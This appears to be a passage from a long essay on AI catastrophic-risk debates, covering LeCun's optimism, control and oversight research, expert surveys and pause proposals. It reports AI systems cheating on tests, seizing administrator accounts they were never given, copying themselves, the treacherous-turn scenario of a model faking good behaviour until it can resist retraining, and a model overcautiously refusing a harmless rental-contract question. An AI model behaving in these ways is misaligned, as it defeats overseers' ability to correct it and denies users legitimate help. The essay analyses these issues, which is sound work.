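An off switch stops only the copies that people can reach. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, two leading models copied themselves more than 60% of the time, according to Antena 3's *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI*. The institute thought they were unlikely to manage this in real conditions, so for now its assessment supports LeCun.

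His last remark assumes that people would recognise the danger in time and then stop. A commenter in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* thinks the real dispute is about how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would act on it. OpenAI had several warnings before the July attack, but its repairs didn't prevent it.

In 2016 LeCun wrote that an AI takeover would need "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*). OpenAI's tests combined impossible tasks, disabled safeguards, a leaky sandbox and missed alarms, which shows that such conjunctions happen, although this one came nowhere near a takeover.

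### When the first failure counts

Suppose a system understands that it has a goal its developers would want to remove. Its best plan is to behave well until it can stop them from retraining it, and then perhaps to take control. Bostrom called this change a "treacherous turn". Developers do all their testing before that point, when a safe system and this one would behave the same way, so they can't tell which one they have, even after years of good results.

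In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but they can't reach it after launch, and some probes have failed in ways that no ground test revealed. DT Next's *Loss of control* reports that Soares nevertheless regards alignment as an engineering problem that people could solve with enough time. He and LeCun disagree mainly about whether engineers would get a second try.

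Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is more pessimistic. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that engineers can make advanced AI safer but never completely safe. He thinks even a small remaining chance of catastrophe is too much, because a superintelligence would keep running and changing. Aircraft aren't completely safe either, but no single crash can kill everyone. However, a small risk adds up to near-certain disaster over time only if it doesn't keep shrinking.

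A system could also fail in this way without deceiving anyone. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Around 2022, he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When his team then trained it on poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote horribly racist poems. Its good behaviour hadn't carried over to a new kind of task. Irving fears a similar failure when systems pass human level, because all the evidence so far comes from weaker systems.

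His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that better models generalise better. Irving agreed that they might, but said one of Anthropic's recent models had refused to discuss his rental contract because it misclassified the question as a cyberattack.

A stronger reply to the pessimists is that if ability grows gradually, some systems will try to escape or deceive people before they are good at it, and people will catch them. The July agents, which wrote in plain words how they planned to cheat, fit this prediction. But catching them helps only if developers can then remove the cause. Christiano (2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) warned in a series of lectures in November that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A developer could then see fewer failures each year while the remaining ones became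 harder to find.

Reed also raised an argument by Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind. Shah argues that companies mostly train models on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for a takeover to succeed, so the models won't learn to attempt one. Irving replied that a plan lasting several years can be made up of an outline and many week-long tasks. He is right that a model could piece such a plan together, but Shah's argument still gives some reassurance that a model wouldn't want to take over, because training on short tasks wouldn't directly reward it.

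In the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) argues that several basic disputes about AI safety will stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. He puts the chance that superintelligence will kill everyone at about 50% and doesn't expect his estimate to leave the range of 10% to 90% before the outcome is known, according to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*. He thinks a system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone, according to *Media Monitor* (2026): hacking, persuading people, concealing its thoughts, and planning with other agents. Companies deliberately train systems for very similar abilities.

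Experiments can settle some disputes earlier than Irving's title suggests. For example, the 2026 incidents showed that a trained model can knowingly cross a limit to get a better score. His claim is most convincing when applied to how a system would behave once it could defeat people, because nobody can safely test this.

### Twenty generations

Suppose each new generation of models has a 2% chance of causing a failure from which people can't recover. The chance of getting through n generations is then

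(1 − 0.02)^n

For 20 generations, that is 67%. If the risk is 1% per generation, it is 82%. The risk could also change from one generation to the next.

| Risk per generation | Chance of getting through 10 | Chance of getting through 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 90% | 82% |
| 2% every time | 82% | 67% |
| 2% at first, falling by a tenth each time | 88% | 84% |
| 2% at first, halving each time | 96% | 96% |
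| 2% at first, rising by a tenth each time | 72% | 30% |

Four of these cases start with the same 2% risk of disaster, but the chance of avoiding disaster ends up anywhere from 30% to 96%. If the risk halves with each generation, that chance stays at about 96% however many generations follow. If companies release a generation every six months, 20 generations would take ten years, though automated research could shorten that.

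Nobody knows how likely each new generation of AI is to cause an unrecoverable failure. No system has caused one yet, but past systems were too weak to do so, so their record is almost no guide to stronger ones. Even 20 generations of dangerous systems without a disaster would not show that the risk was small, because if it were 14% each time, people would still get through all 20 about one time in twenty. The generations also aren't independent. Companies use similar methods, so several could build the same fault into their models at once, and a fault that survives one round of testing may survive the next.

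Repairable failures can lower the rate, as LeCun expects, because they let engineers find a fault before it appears in a more dangerous system. OpenAI's test for unauthorised break-ins, for example, resulted from the July attack. If repairs cut the risk by a tenth from each generation to the next, the chance of getting through 20 generations would rise from 67% to 84%. But each generation is more capable than the last, so the risk will fall only if repairs remove more danger than the new abilities add.

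### Good machines against bad ones

LeCun also expects many well-behaved AI systems to protect people from the bad ones, much as spam filters protect them from spam. In the TIME interview, he said that Facebook's automatic detection of hate speech had risen from about 25% to 95% in five years, though these figures don't show how much hate speech went undetected. A filter that misses one message in twenty is still very useful because a single message rarely does lasting damage, but a defence against engineered diseases would have to miss far fewer threats.

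*Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* gives two conditions for such a defence: people must know how to make the defending AI reliably good, and it must keep a strong advantage over any AI it has to stop. If developers make the defending and attacking AIs by the same methods, the defenders may share the attackers' faults. The July agents were poor guards of one another, since none alerted a person. OpenAI's separate reviewing model, whose job was to watch, did better.

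Keeping the advantage may take a lot of computing power. Irving suspects that the training methods that produce safe systems will be slower than the others, and gives two to ten times slower as an example of a slowdown that companies might accept during a temporary pause. A defender trained that way would need more computing power to keep up with a rival whose developers had skipped the precautions. Defenders might well have more computing power, since most companies and governments would be on their side.

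Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that safety shouldn't depend mainly on how a model behaves. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a shop from a fraudster, but an email provider or a bank can see more of what is going on. They want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They also distinguish a system's abilities from its power. Organisations usually test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones, so a machine that badly misinterpreted its instructions would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

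CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a commentary by a professor, makes a similar point about the old story of a machine that turns the planet into paperclips. The machine would need planning permission for its factories, and its opponents would go to court. The commentary also describes Stanford researchers who used AI to create 16 new viruses. They sent the genetic sequences to a mail-order laboratory, which returned the viruses in test tubes. The AI couldn't make anything without the laboratory, so the laboratory could have been a useful checkpoint, but only if someone checked the orders.

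Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to extend trust gradually works well against an incompetent machine but badly against one that behaves well in order to gain more trust. It also assumes that people decide what access a system gets, whereas the July agents took administrator accounts that nobody had offered them. Resilience helps in both cases by making more failures survivable. With good backups and spare manual controls, a hospital can recover from an attack that would otherwise have closed it.

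In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect superintelligence much sooner. Both groups agreed that alignment is unsolved and that a sufficiently strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people could correct mistakes, like LeCun's, therefore depends partly on having enough time.

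### Checking work that nobody can follow

People can correct a mistake only if they notice it, which gets harder once a machine's work is too advanced for them to follow. Irving gives the example of a program for the board game Go that trains only against a weak opponent. It learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. In the same way, a model rewarded by a weak judge may learn to impress the judge instead of doing good work.

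AI companies hope to strengthen the judge by having models help check other models, which researchers call scalable oversight. One method is debate, which Irving proposed with Christiano and Amodei in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. In an early test, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time without a debate and 89% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels, one of them arguing for the true digit.

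Later experiments used language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. But the human judges would have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it, whereas someone overseeing a superintelligence might not understand the evidence even if they could see all of it.

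Experiments with human debaters exposed a more serious problem. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found several tricks that let a dishonest debater win and changed the rules to stop them, but there was one she couldn't stop. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find, so the honest debater could only say that something must be wrong somewhere.

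Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and the honest debater has time to check 50. They will find the mistake only 5% of the time. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because a correct one may be just as long. Irving says there is still no good solution, and that other forms of scalable oversight could have the same problem. He adds that today's models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of debate, while people can argue for hours, so current tests can't show how superhuman debaters would perform.

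*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. It measured the gap in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players. A player who is 400 points ahead is expected to score about 91%. At that gap, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 9% to 14% in three other games, including one that involved spotting a weakness deliberately hidden in code. The games are far simpler than real supervision, but the results suggest that an oversight method can work much better in a debate than when the stronger side has something to hide.

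David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research agency, doubts that scientists will learn in time how to guarantee that advanced AI systems are reliable, given the economic pressure to use them. He thinks the next best option is to control the systems and limit the damage, Antena 3 reports. Engineers don't need to understand a system's reasoning to restrict what it can access, but every restriction makes the system less useful.

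### Handing over control one decision at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could also lose control without any failure for engineers to repair. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and workers. If machines do the work, that need weakens. A government that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies may have less reason to listen to its citizens, as has happened in some states that depend on oil revenue.

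A ministry might start by letting an AI system draft its budget. The drafts are good, so officials check them less carefully each year. The people who could write a budget themselves eventually retire, and nobody replaces them. Each step saves money, and a ministry that refused would look slow and expensive. After 20 years, the minister still signs the budget, but nobody at the ministry could write a different one.

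In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that directing what AI systems produce is "a role we'll preserve". He also says that managers who want breakthroughs should give good scientists "a very long leash" and get out of their way. When Manyika asks whether people should treat capable AI systems the same way, LeCun says they should only if researchers have already found all the main ideas, and he doesn't believe they have. His answer is a reason to limit AI systems' freedom for now, but it wouldn't stop a company from giving its systems more freedom if it found that they did better work that way.

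A slow loss of control would give people more time to correct it than a sudden takeover would. Voters can demand laws that reserve certain decisions for people, and organisations can keep staff in practice, as airlines do when they have pilots fly by hand. But it is hard to get people to act while each new system seems to be an improvement. An organisation could test how much it depends on AI by running a department without its AI systems for a week. If the department couldn't cope, its managers would be reluctant to switch the systems off, even if the off switch worked perfectly.

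## How do researchers divide on timing and risk, and what separates them?

Nobody can safely test what a machine would do once it could defeat people, so the public debate relies heavily on what experts expect. Their estimates of the risk range from almost 0 to almost 100%, and their predicted dates for human-level machines differ by decades. Part of this spread comes from real disagreement about AI, and the rest from how the question is worded, who answers it and when.

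### Four rounds of one survey

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question on timing is when there will be high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024.

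| Round | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median risk | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% | – |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% | 18.3% |

The dates and the 2024 risk figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey. The risk columns combine answers to two different questions. For 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the median chance that advanced AI's long-run effect will be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The later figures give the chance that AI advances cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes that question in full.

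The mean is well above the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in 2024 a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which goes slightly too far, since few researchers are certain of either outcome, even among those who lean strongly one way. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

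The expected date has moved closer in every round, by 19 years in all. If forecasters can predict that they will soon choose an earlier date, they should choose it now, so the pattern is a reason to suspect that 2042 is also too late. It isn't a strong reason, because the pattern doesn't hold once an earlier poll is included. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled different experts a few years before the first round and got an even chance by 2040 to 2050, roughly what researchers estimated in 2024.

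### Every task, but not every job

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation. In 2023 researchers gave an even chance that this would happen by 2116, 69 years later than 2047, their date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2024 the dates were 2098 for occupations and 2042 for tasks.

The two answers can't both be right. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large. Perhaps people asked about occupations picture the hardest ones to automate, such as surgeon or judge, while people asked about tasks think of a computer getting steadily better. People can cite the same survey to show that researchers expect superhuman machines within 20 years or that they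 expect to wait until the end of the century.

Questions about risk have the same problem, though the differences are smaller. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of a question about the chance of an AI catastrophe. The median answer was 5% for the general version, 5% for one that covered only the next 100 years, and 10% for one that named people's inability to control AI as the cause. The last figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. People probably find a disaster easier to believe when they are given a cause. The time limit made little difference even to the mean, which was 16.2% without the limit and, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), 14.4% with it.

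Researchers who give a high estimate of the risk may still worry more about other things. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which developments in the next 30 years deserved substantial or extreme concern, 83% of respondents chose the easier spread of false information and 46% chose powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

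Readers can misunderstand even a careful question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after a critic complained, according to an update posted under *Introducing LEAP*. The two are different because an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25%.

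### Who answers, and when

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 took part in its survey, and about 10% in 2024. Critics suspect that worried people are more likely to reply. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else's.

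This is a good reply to the suspicion that AI safety campaigners produced the result, but it doesn't show that the 90% who didn't respond in 2024 would have agreed. The newest median is also easy to shift. Of the 1,489 people who answered one of the three versions that year, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. A few dozen more replies from people who thought the risk was small would have brought the median below 10%, and probably down to 5%, because people tend to give round numbers. The apparent doubling of the median since 2023 is therefore weak evidence that opinion changed much, and the mean rose by only two percentage points.

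Self-selected groups can give far higher numbers. People who came to a public event at Harvard about AI's existential risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it started. Their question was slightly different because it concerned unimpeded AI development, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. Sarma and colleagues point to a bias in AI research, which may attract people who expect a lot from it.

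Smaller surveys from autumn 2026 are more recent but less reliable. In November the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, said 60% to 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number. An average would leave out this third group, whose answer may be the most defensible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the 103 AI researchers Cybernews questioned in October favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work.

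The date of AI Impacts' fourth survey matters as much as its sample. Researchers answered it 19 months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face and almost two years before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up. The survey also underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. Its results describe what academic AI researchers thought at the end of 2024, and nobody has yet surveyed them on that scale about the events of 2026.

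### From 2027 to 2098

| Who | Asked | What has to arrive | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 |
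| The institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Users of Metaculus | July 2026 | A general AI system that can also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that replaces a company's whole research staff | 2027 |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting world events, and Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. The dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* assume that such AI arrives before 2100.

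The AI Futures Project, a small group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the earliest date and has revised its forecast the most. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). After METR's report on Anthropic appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

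They add that three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they infer from METR's report. A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but it also shows that their model of AI progress was wrong somewhere, and they say they haven't worked out where. Their methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but nearly all of them use either METR's estimate or figures that Anthropic supplied, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR's estimate is uncertain, and if it is too high, most of the dates will be too early.

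Definitions explain little of the gap between this group and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They expect AI to meet this standard about two decades sooner than the institute's experts expect it to meet an easier one. The main difference is probably what each group expects to happen once AI does AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect a strong feedback loop, while researchers have traditionally doubted it. When AI Impacts asked in 2016 about the argument for an intelligence explosion, half of the respondents thought it was probably wrong, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

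People can also agree about AI's test results but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on tests. It adds that someone could predict equally high scores and still expect a long wait, because they think the tests are a poor guide to performance in real work. LeCun takes a similar view of language models' success in mathematics and programming.

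### Too slow, or too fast?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the company heads promised within six months took six to 18 months.

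In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest task, by METR's measure, that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a four-hour horizon, already longer than all three forecasts for December.

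AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) offers contrary evidence. The website tracks the most prominent public predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Only one had come true, the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too optimistic about AI, including Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

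Five predictions chosen for being attention-grabbing are a poor sample, and marking them only right or wrong hides how far off each one was. The website counts Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as a miss. Anthropic's own share had passed 80% by May 2026, so the forecast was too early and too broad, but not absurd. Hinton's was much worse, because hospitals still need radiologists years after the date he gave. He was right that computers would get good at reading scans, but he underestimated how much else the job involves. The same gap between tasks and occupations divides the answers to AI Impacts' two questions.

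Epoch AI also says forecasters overestimated progress on some of the tests it checked for 2025, so "almost everyone was too slow" doesn't hold for every measure. Still, forecasters have mostly underestimated general progress recently, which counts against the institute's forecast of 2050 more than against AI Futures' forecast of 2027. These errors don't confirm the 2027 forecast, since predicting progress over 18 months is easier than predicting when a machine nobody has built will arrive.

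Estimates of extinction risk have no track record. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Shendruk (2026) complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a number like 10% makes a guess sound like a measurement. Both are right that these percentages lack the kind of data that accident records give an insurer. AI Impacts accepts that there is little reason to think such forecasts are very reliable. It replies that governments rely on guesses about the future whenever they decide whether to regulate something, and that the survey refutes the once common claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. This is a sensible use of the numbers, which are good evidence of what researchers believe but poor evidence of what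 will happen.

### What one person means by 10%

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at over 10% "within the next decade". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quoted him correctly in its text but wrote "this decade" in its summary, and Shendruk's critique changed the deadline to 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 1% a year, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean more than twice that.

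A risk estimate needs a time horizon and a description of the event, but lists of estimates usually omit both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy to below 0.01% for LeCun, and warns that the people listed mean different things by "doom". Christiano's listed figure of 46% comes from a 2023 blog post, where he estimated the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, by any means, within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

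| Person | Estimate | Event | Horizon or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, December 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI causes human extinction | Within 30 years |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | "meaningful risk" | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "very near term" |
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | about 50% | Superintelligence kills everyone | No date |
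| Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), 2026 | at least 10% | Human extinction | No date |
| Yann LeCun | below 0.01% | "Doom" | No date |

Hubinger is more worried than Hinton, though they sound as if they agree. At a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance in ten years becomes 27% in 30. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano, but his words include no number, and a loss of control needn't kill anyone. They do express more urgency than his 2023 figures, which counted time only from when someone had built powerful AI.

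Irving and Nanda gave their estimates in interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former employees of leading AI companies. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and 12 of the 22 interviews have been published. Nanda called his own figure absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her as well, since an AI company pays her.

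Even two people who give the same number for the same event and the same date may disagree about AI. Someone's risk for 2050 is roughly

(chance that superintelligence exists by 2050) × (chance of catastrophe if it does)

Suppose Anna sees a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives soon and a 50% chance that people fail to control it if it does, while Ben puts these chances at 80% and 12.5%. Both put the overall risk at 10%, but Anna is more worried about control and Ben expects superintelligence sooner. If a company built one tomorrow, Anna's estimate would rise to 50% and Ben's only to 12.5%. A survey that records only the overall risk can't distinguish their views or show whether news about the pace of AI should frighten them.

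Forecasts also include guesses about what people will do. A reader of Hanania's article points out that some low estimates may assume governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. Citing such an estimate as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake.

### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the reasons people give rather than their numerical estimates. They used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, from 2018 to March 2026. The models split each argument into its conclusion and premises and sorted the premises by type. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

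The models then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They called a disagreement a root if it didn't depend on any other. For example, two people may disagree about whether governments should act now only because they disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. In that case, the disagreement about timing is the root.

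| Type of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems can stop bad ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI will improve gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | People have found countermeasures to past technologies | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. Relative to their share of the premises, forecasts cause more than twice as many root disagreements as expected, and factual claims cause about half as many as expected. Optimists and pessimists mostly accept the same description of today's AI and disagree about what it will lead to.

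Koçak and colleagues also grouped the causal arguments on each side. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people. The most common optimistic argument, made by ten, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Fewer optimists argued, as LeCun does, that machines designed by people won't have the drives that evolution produced. Much of the optimism about control on this podcast was therefore optimism about timing, and a shorter timeline would undermine it even without new evidence about whether people can control a superintelligence.

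### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The study directly compares two of Fridman's guests, who appeared on separate episodes in 2024. LeCun argued, as he has elsewhere, that gradual development and well-behaved AI systems would keep the risks manageable. He also expected breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without faults for a hundred years or more, while the system kept changing itself and hostile people interfered with it. The system could also store unchecked parts of its code elsewhere.

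The models traced seven disagreements to three underlying ones. The two men disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is any evidence about failures that nobody survives. The other four disagreements all follow from the one about pace.

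Measurements can narrow the first disagreement, and METR's evidence of a faster pace at Anthropic counts against LeCun, though not decisively. Tests in which some AI systems defend a network against others would provide evidence on the second. The third is harder to settle because, although the study labels it factual, both men know the same history and disagree about whether it applies to superintelligent AI. So another century of successful countermeasures to ordinary technologies wouldn't answer Yampolskiy.

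Koçak and colleagues say the disagreement between Yampolskiy and LeCun is "Not a clash of values", since both find extinction unacceptable. The two men do agree on that, but Yampolskiy won't accept even a small risk of catastrophe, while LeCun accepts some harm from early mistakes. Even if they agreed that the risk was 1%, they might still disagree about whether to build superintelligent AI. Values may therefore matter more to decisions about AI than their 11% share of root disagreements suggests.

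That share is also one of the less certain figures, because speakers often leave their values unstated and the models had to infer about two-fifths of all value premises. Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek did the first analysis at each step, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made the final decision. Two people checked a sample of 200 arguments. The study's error margins account for the fact that the thousands of pairs all come from fewer than 200 conclusions, but they can't correct for the choice of podcast. Its host likes technical questions, which probably brings out causal arguments, and philosophers or trade unionists might have disagreed about different things. The last episode also came out before the July attack.

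### Sceptics and worriers in one room

An earlier project supports the finding about values. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 worried about it exchange arguments for weeks. It published the results in March 2024. Koçak and colleagues read the results as evidence that the two groups disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and note that the groups' views converged little.

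| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (median) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

The worried experts' risk estimates started out 250 times as high as the sceptics' and were still more than 160 times as high at the end. Misunderstanding can't have been the main reason they disagreed, because each side had plenty of time to learn what the other thought.

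The institute also asked which events before 2030 would change the participants' minds. The most persuasive would have been a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, but even that would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap on average. So far, models have copied themselves in tests but probably couldn't yet do so in real conditions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face gathered access to get better scores, not to survive. A sceptic could reasonably say that the event hasn't happened, while a worried expert could reasonably say that most of its parts have.

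The two groups disagreed much less about the longer term. The sceptics gave about a 30% chance, and the worried experts about 40%, that AI would cause extinction or a severe fall in human welfare within the next thousand years. So the sceptics were not confident that people could control advanced AI forever. They mostly doubted that the danger would come this century, so sceptics of this kind have more reason than worried experts to reconsider if the forecasts for 2027 begin to come true.

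## Should development be paused?

Researchers may disagree about the risk for years, but companies and governments have to decide now how fast to develop AI. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay asking for limits on the technology they are racing to build. Neither asked for a pause, meaning a halt or delay in building more capable AI. Others have proposed pauses that range from halting a few training runs to halting a whole field of research.

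### What would stop, and for how long

The best-known proposal is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023. Its signatories, who included Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The leading laboratories did not pause their training.

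In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and control it, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Under such a ban, companies could keep improving ordinary models, but someone would have to decide which training runs might produce a superintelligence.

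Yudkowsky and Soares go further and want nations to enforce a global ban that also covers large computing centres and research into better algorithms, according to the summary of their book in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until federal safety rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and an earlier Common Dreams report.

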